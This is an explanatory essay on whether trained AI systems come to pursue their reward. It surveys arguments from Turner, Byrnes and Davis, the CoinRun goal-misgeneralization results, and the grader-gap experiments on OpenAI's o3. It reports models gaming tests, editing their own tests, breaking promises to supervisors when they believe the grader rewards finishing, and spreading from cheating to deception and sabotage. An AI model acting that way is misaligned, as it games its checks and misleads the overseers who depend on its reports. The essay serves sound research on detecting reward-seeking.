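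Mikulik summed this up as "utility ≠ reward", using "utility" loosely for whatever a system pursues, not in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. The argument is that in standard reinforcement learning, the policy picks each action without access to the reward for it, and the training program uses that reward afterward to adjust the policy. The policy can therefore pursue only something it has access to, which may or may not correlate with the reward.

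This argument is weaker if the designer shows the system its reward, as a video game shows a running score. One commenter on Mikulik's essay imagined a light in the corner of our vision that came on whenever we did something that increased our number of descendants. Evolution might then have made people want the light, and some might later have looked for ways to turn it on without having more descendants.

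Turner argues that reward is usually not what a trained system optimizes. Suppose a trainer presses a button to give a robot reward each time it puts trash in a bin. Training strengthens whatever computations led to the action, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. If the robot later learns that the button delivers reward, Turner's argument implies that it still has no particular reason to press it. Its past rewards strengthened decisions about trash, and pressing the button would only train it to press the button more, which wouldn't help it put trash in the bin.

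Turner also holds that a reward is not a kind of utility, because a utility describes how good an outcome is, while a reward changes the system that receives it. Designers' practice partly supports this. They often add small rewards for progress, such as 0.1 for each step toward the exit of a maze, without thinking that the steps are valuable in themselves.

Turner's essay making this case dealt with policy-gradient methods and left open how pretraining would affect the argument. In 2025 Turner added a point missing from the essay: language models are exposed to text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so they can reason about reward from the start, and training may strengthen that reasoning.

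Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might resemble the brain, gives another reason not to equate specifying a loss with writing down a utility. Byrnes argues that genes build brain circuits that act something like loss functions. Such a circuit can respond to a sweet taste, but it can't refer directly to "my children will have rich, fulfilling lives", because a person acquires that concept only by learning. If people have utility functions at all, they are full of learned concepts. Similarly, an engineer has to write the loss in terms of what the training program can measure, such as pixels or test results.

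Byrnes adds that the reward function alone is not enough to predict what a reinforcement learning system will do. Of two systems with the same reward function, one may plan by predicting future rewards while the other only repeats actions that were rewarded before. They would respond differently to news that the reward had moved.

### What a fitted line contains

Zack Davis questions whether it makes sense to look for a loss inside a trained model. In *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators* (2024), Davis describes training a neural network as curve fitting. Someone who fits a line to data by least squares does not expect the line to contain a representation of squared error. Likewise, in the umbrella shop example, the prediction of 4 minimizes squared error and the prediction of 2 minimizes absolute error, but neither number contains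 the rule that selected it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky warned that training an AI on an exact loss does not create an explicit representation of that loss inside it. Davis, in response, agrees but asks why anyone would want such a representation. Davis argues that a loss function implies nothing without data, so anyone who discusses the implications of a loss such as negative log likelihood should specify the data.

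A reply in the comments of *deep learning is function approximation* is that "loss" can also mean the loss together with its data. Squared error doesn't determine a best prediction for the umbrella shop until it is combined with the shop's three sales figures, which make 4 the best prediction. With the data fixed, the loss ranks predictors as a utility function ranks options. An agent that wanted to minimize squared error on those three days would then choose the constant prediction of 4.

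This reply is correct, and it shows that Davis and Yudkowsky were partly using one word for two things. But it is easy to describe a predictor as an agent in this way. An agent that wanted to match the mean, or one that liked the number 4, would also predict 4, and these agents would make different predictions as soon as sales changed. The commenter accepts a version of this point. Even a model with the lowest possible loss on its data might not search for low loss, and the data do not determine what it does on new inputs.

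Davis can't rule out that a fitted function might contain an agent, but expects danger to come instead from people who deliberately build agents with fitted functions as parts. For example, a system might search for actions that a fitted function predicts will increase a bank balance. If fraud increases the balance, the search will find fraud. The function would be generalizing as its designer expected, and the mistake would be choosing that function.

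Davis quotes an engineer who compares the debate to discussing crash tests with people who insist that a car's wheels must be made of little cars. Critics answered that "function approximation" leaves out how a model computes its function. Looking ahead is so useful in chess that a network trained to play strongly may well contain some form of search. The critics have a point, since a complete list of a grandmaster's replies to every position would also be a function, and the grandmaster who produced it wanted to win. The car analogy shows that training on a loss doesn't put the loss into the model, but it doesn't show that the model has no goals.

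### The case that training favors systems that pursue reward

A trained system need not pursue its loss or reward, but it might, and there is a serious argument that training pushes it toward doing so.

*The behavioral selection model* defines *cognitive patterns* as computations in a model that influence its actions. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns that lead to high-reward actions. A pattern that directs the model toward reward itself will lead to such actions wherever the model can identify what the grader rewards, so training will strengthen it.

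Suppose a coding system trains on ten tasks and earns 1 point for each task where its code passes the tests. Nine have correct tests, and the tenth has a faulty test that only wrong code can pass.

| What the system aims at | Average reward on the ten tasks | Reward on a new task with a different faulty test |
|---|---|---|
| Correct code | 0.9 | 0 |
| Correct code, with an exception for the known fault | 1.0 | 0 |
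| Passing whatever test it faces | 1.0 | 1 |

Training on the ten tasks works against the first system, which is the one the developer wanted. It doesn't distinguish between the other two, but the second system needs another exception for each new kind of fault, while the third already passes if it can recognize the fault.

This bears on Turner's objection that selecting for reward also selects for everything that goes along with reward, so it gives no special advantage to systems that pursue reward. In the maze, going to doors or to red things earned just as much reward as pursuing reward did. The objection is a good one when training is narrow, but when training covers thousands of different tasks, fewer goals lead to reward in all of them, and pursuing reward is one of the few that always does.

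The behavioral selection model describes three kinds of system that could earn the highest reward, but does not conclude that training will produce reward-seekers. *Fitness-seekers* want reward itself, or something close to it, such as keeping their influence over how the deployed model behaves. *Schemers* want some long-term outcome and earn reward because doing so gets them deployed. *Kludges* have a collection of narrower aims that together happen to earn full reward. Such aims may apply only in some situations, and some are more like habits than goals.

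Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) gives a reason to take the first kind seriously. Reward is a simple goal, and a system can pursue it without reasoning about how reward would serve some further end. But the same is true of several similar goals, which can lead to different behavior. Suppose developers test a system by credibly offering it a high reward for doing something harmful. A system that wants reward will accept, while one that wants to keep its influence will decline because accepting would lead the developers to retrain it.

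Selection also doesn't fully determine which kind of system training produces. Nearly all of the many possible long-term goals give a schemer a reason to behave well in training, which makes scheming more likely than if only one goal worked. But a schemer has to reason about why reward is useful, and training may favor systems that skip this step. Training also stops well before behavior is optimal, and much of the behavior of today's models still comes from pretraining. *The behavioral selection model* therefore treats selection like evidence in Bayesian reasoning and combines it with how likely each kind of system was beforehand.

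A reply in *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a discussion of Turner's claim, describes a case in which training produces something that responds to reward. A network repeatedly chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. Simple policy-gradient training teaches it to choose the left lever. If the experimenter then stops training and swaps the levers, the network keeps choosing left forever.

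We could train a second network by the same method, but give it a memory, feed it the history of its rewards, and occasionally swap the levers. After training, this network would respond to a swap by trying the old lever a few more times and then switching, with no change to its parameters. If the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, each failure multiplies the odds that a swap has occurred by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Five failures in a row multiply them by 1,024. If the chance of a swap was initially 1 in 1,000, a swap is now slightly more likely than not, so the network should switch levers.

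This refutes any claim that policy-gradient training can never produce a system that tracks reward. It doesn't show that such systems are typical, because the second network received its rewards as an input, which is the exception to Mikulik's argument about access. According to the reply, once the network has solved the problem, a short rule could replace it. The rule repeats the last choice if recent rewards are high enough and otherwise switches, and few people would say that it wants anything.

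*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a mathematical model to study when reasoning about reward should prevail. The model divides a system's attempts at a task into those that involve such reasoning and those that don't. Reasoning about reward can spread if it makes success more likely, or if attempts that use it improve faster than those that don't. But as the system learns to succeed without it, the advantage shrinks and the spread stops, so the outcome depends on whether the reasoning becomes common before that happens.

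A simplified version shows why the variety of training matters. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that involve reasoning about reward, and let $g$ be the resulting increase in the success rate. With $N$ environments that fully share what the system learns about using this reasoning, policy-gradient training changes $p$ according to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = N\,p(1-p)\,g.$$

Suppose that the advantage $g$ fades at the same speed in every environment, so that each environment contributes a fixed total push. Solving the equation then shows that bringing $p$ up to 50% takes a push of about 108 from a starting share of 1% and about 1,013 from 0.1%. A system that is ten times less likely to think about reward at the start therefore needs about nine times as many environments. In the full model, more environments can also make up for a lower starting share. The relationship is roughly a straight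 line on log-log axes, so each tenfold fall in the starting share multiplies the number of environments needed by about the same factor.

This result depends on the assumption that reasoning about reward helps on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. *Physics of RL* calls some of its own assumptions unrealistic, including that getting better at a task in the ordinary way does not help a system that reasons about reward. One commenter notes that such reasoning also has a downside, so training might not favor it where it only adds to a skill the system needs anyway. Another points out that arithmetic carries over between tasks very well but is not a form of reward-seeking.

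In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tested it on several reinforcement learning setups. The framework should help researchers replace verbal arguments about selection with measurements.

A follow-up to the 2025 essay, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that the model omits the effect of a system's own reflection on what it pursues, and that this effect might turn out to be the dominant one. It also explains why motives matter even when training behavior is identical. A system that cheats on tests because it wants reward may find new ways to get reward after deployment, while one that cheats out of a collection of narrow habits is less likely to carry out a strategy it has never used.

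### How pretraining differs from reinforcement learning

The selection argument is much stronger for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, because the model is trained on answers it produces, whereas in pretraining it predicts text that people wrote. The formula in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) shows that the reinforcement learning objective is the average reward over the model's own answers.

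Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen only what the model tries. If a base model gives the correct next word a probability of one in a million, training on log loss still raises that probability. But if a model in reinforcement learning has a one in a million chance of trying some trick on each attempt at a task, there is only about a 1% chance that it will try the trick at all in 10,000 attempts. The behavioral selection model suggests that many current models finish training without learning to cheat in ways that would have earned reward, because they never came across them.

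Ordinary pretraining can reward only the first of the three ways to lower the stored loss in the thermometer example. A model's prediction has no effect on which word comes next in the text, so training cannot reward making the world more predictable or altering the stored loss. In reinforcement learning, a coding system may be able to edit the tests that determine its reward. If it does so and the reward goes up, training will make the edit more likely next time.

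Pretraining could still produce a system with goals, because people with goals wrote much of the training text. To predict a chess player's moves, a model may need to represent the player's wish to win, and it might then act on a similar wish when someone asks it to play. That wish would come from the data, and it wouldn't be a wish for low log loss.

Researchers have begun to test whether reinforcement learning makes models care about reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that versions of OpenAI's o3 sided with their grader more often as reinforcement learning went on. However, vigji could not reproduce the effect in the open model Olmo 3 (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026).

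### Whether log loss makes a model value truth

The LessWrong post *Why doesn't the presence of log-loss for probabilistic models (e.g. sequence prediction)* [...] starts from the fact that most successful models train on log loss, which becomes a utility function when multiplied by −1. The post infers that any capable model must place some value on truth, and that its values must therefore overlap with ours.

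The first step is mathematically valid. The second step goes from a function that one can write down (Turner's second use) to a preference that the model has (the fourth). A model can predict well without wanting to, just as the number 4 can minimize a squared error without wanting anything.

The argument also wrongly assumes that log loss on text rewards truth, when it rewards predicting the text. If 80% of the documents that mention a battle give the same wrong date, the model with the lowest expected loss will assign that date a probability of 80%, even if the model internally represents the right one.

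A more modest claim, which the post calls *instrumental convergence*, holds up better. Accurate beliefs are useful for almost any goal, so capable systems will tend to have them whatever else they want. But agreeing about the facts doesn't bring their goals closer together. A burglar and a security guard, for example, both benefit from knowing where the alarm is.

Even a system that valued truth for its own sake might not value it enough to matter. Suppose a system's utility is the accuracy of its beliefs, on a scale from 0 to 1, plus the number of paperclips in the world. It shares one of our values, but would give up all its accuracy for two more paperclips.

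### Jaynes on people with similar losses

In *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*, the physicist E. T. Jaynes claims that people with similar prior probabilities get along because they see the world in the same way. But he thinks people with similar loss functions come into conflict because they want the same thing, while people with different ones can trade.

Davis replies in *We Are Less Wrong than E. T. Jaynes on Loss Functions* that this holds only for goals that refer to oneself. Suppose Ann and Ben are hungry and there is one loaf. Each has the loss "1 if I am hungry, 0 if I am not". The wording is the same, but if Ann eats the loaf, her loss is 0 and Ben's is 1. They rank the outcomes in opposite ways, so their loss functions are not similar for making decisions. By contrast, two doctors who both want as few measles cases in their city as possible rank every outcome the same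 way, and each welcomes the other's help.

A commenter objected that Jaynes was writing about people, not agents in general, and Davis accepted this as fair. But the objection is a weaker defense of the passage than it may seem, because Davis had already pointed out that people also have goals beyond themselves, as the two doctors do.

Self-regarding goals don't always lead to conflict either. In another commenter's example, one person has two right shoes, another has two left shoes, and each wants a wearable pair for themselves. If they swap one shoe each, both get a pair. Their goals have the same form, and they can trade because they own different things. Ann and Ben were in conflict because there was only one loaf.

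Jaynes's claim about different loss functions also needs a condition, because trade requires that each party can give up something the other values more. If one neighbor wants a shared plot to be a garden and the other wants a car park, their goals are quite different, but neither can have the whole plot without the other losing it.

A commenter defends Jaynes by citing the long struggle over Jerusalem, whose sides seem to want very similar things. But each side wants to control the city itself, so this case is more like the loaf than the measles. The same distinction applies to the paperclip maximizers that Davis uses for contrast. Two machines that each want as many paperclips as possible to exist have no reason to fight over who makes them, but they would have a reason to fight if each wanted to own the most.

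## Testing whether a trained model pursues its training signal

More training mazes would not separate the policy that heads for doors from the policy that heads for red things, but a single maze with a blue door and a red ball does. A model that does what its users want and a model that does whatever earns reward pose the same problem, because they behave alike for as long as the reward goes to what users want. A test of which one training has produced has five steps:

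1. State the rival hypotheses about what the model pursues, including the possibility that it pursues nothing and acts from habit.
2. Find a situation in which the hypotheses predict different behavior.
3. Keep the task and the instructions identical in every run, since a model that merely obeys will behave differently when its instructions change.
4. Change what the model believes earns reward, and measure whether its behavior follows.
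5. Repeat the test on versions of the model from earlier and later in training, to separate what reinforcement learning added from what was already there.

### A coin at the end of the level

The best-known early test used only the first two steps. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, so going to the end earned the same reward as going for the coin.

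Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agents could still get past the obstacles, but they tended to miss the coin and continue to the end of the level. More training of the same kind would not have helped. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up that used the same training recipe, trained its agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, and none of those levels rewarded seeking the coin more than seeking the wall.

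Such a test needs careful scoring because an agent that runs to the right will sometimes bump into the coin. Suppose that in 100 levels an agent gets the coin 60 times, dies 10 times, and reaches the end without the coin 30 times. The 60 successes and 10 deaths are compatible with either goal, so the 30 misses are the clearest evidence. Langosco and colleagues counted such misses. The total number of coins collected is harder to interpret. In *CoinRun*, a standard agent did 3.63% better than a baseline when the coin was moved, but this might only mean that it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

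Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. The more often the coin was placed randomly, the less likely an agent was to run past it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that modestly varying the coin's position in training, within the last 20% of the level, was enough to get agents to collect coins anywhere in the level.

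*CoinRun* reports a different remedy. Its agent trained on the usual levels, with the coin at the end, then kept learning on levels where the coin had been moved and the agent received no information about reward. It learned to go for the coin. The standard agent received the same rewards on the same training levels but learned to go to the end. An agent's goal therefore depended on the learning method and the additional levels, not just on those rewards.

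These results support Alex Turner's view that a reward shapes a system's behavior without becoming its goal. The designers rewarded agents for reaching the coin, and the agents learned to run to the right. However, the test could not have detected an agent that wanted reward. Such an agent would have only ever received reward at the end of a level, so it might reasonably expect to find it there again and would also run past the coin. Distinguishing an agent that wants reward from one that wants to reach the wall requires a system that has beliefs about what earns reward, and a way to change those beliefs.

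### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Language models can have such beliefs. In one test, a user asked a late training version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number. A stray block of data next to the request described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader is the process that scores the model's outputs. The paper measures reward-seeking in four versions that OpenAI saved during a single reinforcement learning run for o3. The run aimed to raise capabilities and included no safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

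The simplest test is to state the grader's preference in the prompt, as in the odd-number example. Højmark and colleagues thought this unreliable because a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognize it as a test. One model decided to side with users over the grader because it expected graders to reward that choice, so its answer looked loyal to users even though it came from the motive the test was supposed to detect.

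The researchers used *synthetic document finetuning* instead. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, that treat an invented fact as true. The researchers then train the model they are testing to predict these documents, with the same kind of loss as in pretraining. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describes about 4,600 documents for each invented fact. The documents covered what people or graders prefer and avoided describing how AI models respond, because the model being tested could otherwise have copied the responses described.

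The invented facts were about three choices in programming style that have no right answer: whether to put text in single or double quotes, which of two ways to build a list, and which of two ways to handle errors. The documents assigned preferences to the grader, the users, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional European Union law. Højmark and colleagues included the law as a control, expecting it to matter least.

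Teaching the model one preference at a time did not work. If a model learns that the grader rewards double quotes and starts using them, it may be after reward, or it may have inferred that users like double quotes too. This problem came up in an early trial. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must endorse European law, and adopted the style. Højmark and colleagues therefore taught each copy of a model two opposed preferences, and taught a second copy the reverse:

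| What the model goes by | Grader prefers double quotes, users prefer single | Grader prefers single quotes, users prefer double |
|---|---|---|
| A habit of using single quotes | Single | Single |
| What users prefer | Single | Double |
| What the grader rewards | Double | Single |

If $G$ is the grader, $D$ the opposing party, $f$ a style and $\neg f$ its opposite, the *grader gap* is

$$\text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

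If the first copy uses double quotes in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model acting purely out of habit has a gap of zero, and a model that follows its users has a negative gap.

The paper reports most gaps in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it doesn't. Log-odds correct for the fact that a rate near 100% has little room to rise. On that scale, a rise from 50% to 73% is about as large as one from 95% to 98%.

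### How far o3 sided with the grader

Højmark and colleagues trained 144 copies of o3, 36 for each of four versions, to cover every combination of six pairs of parties, three styles and two directions. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. Averaged over all 14, the gap in the grader's favor rose from the early to the late versions, whether the opposing party was the users, OpenAI's leadership or the European law. For pairs without the grader, the gap changed comparatively little.

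The increase was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping a promise, but smaller and partly uncertain on ordinary programming exercises and on coding tasks that included a moral dilemma. Højmark and colleagues do not know why. The models may seek reward less on the tasks with the smaller increase, or they may be worse at recalling the documents.

Quotation marks harm nobody, so the researchers also tested honesty. In the promise task, the model has to promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds that it cannot finish the job without it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the job at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that demands honesty. The other set reversed the two. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

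| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the job finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The odds of a broken promise were higher when the grader rewarded finishing than when it rewarded honesty, about twice as high for the early version and about 68 times as high for the late one. In a second task, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator, the gap was again small for the early version and large for the late one.

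The late version broke its promise about as often before it had read any of the documents, so the 87% doesn't show that a belief about the grader made an honest model lie. The opposite belief about the grader did change its behavior, cutting the rate to 9%. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets of documents pushed the models toward honesty simply by discussing it so much. Any such push did not noticeably lower the late version's rate when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, even though it had also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty.

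In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an example, the late version recalled that the leadership counts any broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that its answers usually get a good grade when the tests pass, then made the promise and broke it.

On these tasks, the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. This is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that reward only shapes behavior and never becomes something a model takes into account, but it is compatible with Turner's more careful position, which allows exceptions.

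### Whether the gap measures the right thing

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On the short Python problems, the gaps correctly showed which party each copy had been trained to please. For the copy trained to please the grader, the gap between the grader and users on one style was 81 points.

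The method did less well on the copy trained to please users. On three of four sets of tasks, that copy leaned slightly toward the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this more to the copy than to the method, since the original model already leaned toward the grader and the copy had moved some way toward users. That is plausible, but it means the sign of the gap does not reliably show which party a model was trained to please. The change in the gap between two versions of a model is better evidence, and the main o3 result is such a change.

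They also measured two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. For one of the three styles, the average gap in the grader's favor was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, which Redwood had independently judged to have taken up cheating less strongly, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. A model might cheat without seeking reward, for example by habitually marking difficult tests as "skip" without representing a grader at all. But these two models responded to beliefs about quotation marks and lists, which had nothing to do with how they had learned to cheat.

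There are several other possible explanations of the o3 result. Later versions may be better at absorbing documents, or may reason for longer and so have more chances to recall them. The flat gaps between the other parties don't rule this out. Suppose that every version leans equally toward the grader, and that a version that fully absorbs the documents has a gap of 2 on the log-odds scale. A version that absorbs half of what it reads would then have a gap of 1. Between users and leadership, with no lean either way, the gap would be zero for both versions. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation and several others, and concluded that none adequately accounts for the increase.

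The grader gap could also rise because reinforcement learning makes a model think of graders more readily, even if its priorities stay the same. In a second published transcript, the late version remembered that the grader preferred single quotes but not that the leadership preferred double ones. It used single quotes, but it did not choose the grader over the leadership, because it had recalled only one of the two preferences. Such a model still counts as reward-seeking on the paper's definition, because it acts on its beliefs about the grader. Reminding it of what its developers want might be enough to change its behavior, but that would not work on a model that had weighed both preferences and sided with the grader.

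A model may also treat the grader as the authority on what the task is. During training, finishing a coding task meant passing the tests, so a model trying to do the task properly could use the grader's standards as a guide. This explanation fits the quotation-mark results better than the broken promises, where the model misled its supervisor. The definition also covers both a model that values reward for its own sake and one that seeks reward to avoid further training. These models would behave differently from each other if the grader lost its power over them, but the experiment did not test that.

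Finally, all four versions come from one training run at one company. vigji attempted the replication on Olmo 3 because its developers had published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. vigji did not find the effect, which shows that such training does not always produce it. This does not refute the o3 result, because the two models differ in many other ways, including how they were trained.

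### What models write and what they represent

Counting how often a model mentions graders in its written reasoning would take much less compute than training 144 copies, but it could miss large differences in behavior. On tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, the early and late versions of o3 reasoned openly about graders at similar rates, in 30% to 32% of transcripts. Yet in the honesty tests, one version's behavior depended on the grader much more than the other's.

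A model can also write about graders without trying to please them. OpenAI uses the term *metagaming* for reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the task's scenario, as when a board-game player chooses a move using knowledge from outside the game. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might reason this way and then ignore the grader, or even act against the grader's preferences.

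A model may also represent a grader without mentioning one. Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during reinforcement learning and found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, although neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader. The model's behavior changed and its training reward fell, so the representation was helping it earn reward. This network therefore differs from the fitted line in Zack Davis's comparison, which contains nothing that corresponds to its squared error. Højmark and colleagues rightly classify these findings as evidence of awareness. The findings don't show that the model pursues reward, because awareness of a grader can help a model earn reward whatever its goals are.

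### When cheating spreads

Anthropic's study of reward hacking, published in November 2025, examined what else a model learns when cheating earns it reward. The researchers trained a model in coding environments from the company's own training, where it could pass the tests without solving the task. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also became more likely to misbehave in situations that had little to do with coding, including by deceiving people and sabotaging work.

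*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* interprets this kind of spread as a sign that models come to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task. That explains why a model that cheats on one test would cheat on others, but it explains less well why the model would misbehave where nobody offers a reward for it. A rival explanation is that training strengthened something broader than the cheating, such as a tendency to act like a character who breaks rules. The pretraining text contains many such characters, and they break rules in settings other than coding tests.

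The study's most useful evidence on this point came from *inoculation prompting*, in which researchers tell the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable in this setting. The model still cheats and earns reward for it, but the cheating spreads less to other behavior. If the reward alone determined what the model learned, a sentence in the prompt should have made little difference. The result favors Turner's account, in which reward strengthens whatever computations produced the action. A model that cheats with permission may write the same code as one that cheats against its instructions, but using different computations. The remedy is only partial, and later work found that it can still lead to undesirable behavior.

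The result is therefore a concern for developers, but it is not clear evidence of reward-seeking. Earning reward for cheating can make a model less trustworthy even if the model never comes to care about reward.

### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

These experiments show what particular models had learned, but they don't explain why training produced that result. Apollo Research's framework, *Trait Selection Decomposition*, measures the training pressures behind such changes. Teun van der Weij developed it with colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

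The simplest such pressure is the difference in reward between attempts that show a trait and attempts that don't. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 10% of its attempts, and succeeds in 80% of those and 60% of the rest. Of every 100 attempts, 62 succeed, and the model thinks about the grader in 8 of those. If the developer trains the model to imitate its successes, the share of attempts in which it thinks about the grader should rise from 10% to 8/62, or about 13%.

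A raw difference in success rates can mislead, however. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 30% of attempts on easy tasks and 10% of attempts on hard ones, and that this never affects the result. It succeeds in 90% of easy attempts and 20% of hard ones. With equal numbers of both, attempts in which it thinks about the grader succeed 72.5% of the time and the others 50.6%. Thinking about the grader looks useful only because it is more common on easy tasks. Many training methods compare attempts at the same task with each other, which would remove this apparent advantage. Testing whether training favors reward-seeking therefore requires measuring its advantage the way the training method does.

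The framework predicts that more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. It predicts this even if the total amount of computation stays the same, because narrower strategies then get less practice. *Physics of RL* had reached a similar conclusion from a simpler model, in which more environments increased the total push toward reward-seeking.

A small calculation shows how this works. In each environment, a model gives a weight of 10% to a trick that works only there, 0.1% to a general strategy that works everywhere, and the rest to approaches that fail. Each training episode multiplies the weight of every strategy that would have succeeded in it by 1.01, much as Hedge adjusts the weights of its advisers. The weights are then rescaled to sum to 1. The developer can afford 1,000 episodes and divides them equally among the environments:

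| Environments | Episodes in each | Final share of the local trick | Final share of the general strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 99% | 1% |
| 2 | 500 | 40% | 58% |
| 10 | 100 | 1% | 95% |

The general strategy gets 1,000 episodes of practice in every row, while a trick gets practice only in its own environment. The extra practice is enough for the general strategy to overcome a starting weight 100 times smaller than a trick's.

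The general strategy in this calculation doesn't have to be reward-seeking. Following instructions also works everywhere if the graders reward it. Suppose 1% of the graders are faulty and reward something else, and a reward-seeker can always tell what they reward. Over 1,000 episodes, the reward-seeker succeeds 10 more times than the model that follows instructions, which raises its relative weight by only about 10%. Over 100,000 episodes, it succeeds 1,000 more times, and its relative weight rises by a factor of about 21,000. Small faults in grading can therefore strongly favor reward-seeking in long training runs. The advantage would be smaller if the reward-seeker sometimes misjudged the graders, or if thinking about them took effort away from the task.

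In CoinRun, by contrast, variety improved safety. Moving the coin around in training created levels where running to the right failed, so the agents learned the goal their designers wanted. This remedy works only if the unwanted rule fails in some of the new environments. A model that always does what earns reward never fails in this way, however many environments the developer adds, so Højmark and colleagues think reward-seeking may be hard to train away. Correcting the faulty graders would remove reward-seeking's advantage, but reward-seeking would still earn as much reward as the behavior the developer wanted.

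Researchers could test the prediction about variety directly by training copies of one model with the same amount of computation but different numbers of environments, and measuring the grader gap in each copy. If the prediction is right, the gap should grow with the number of environments, but grow less if they first repair the faulty graders.
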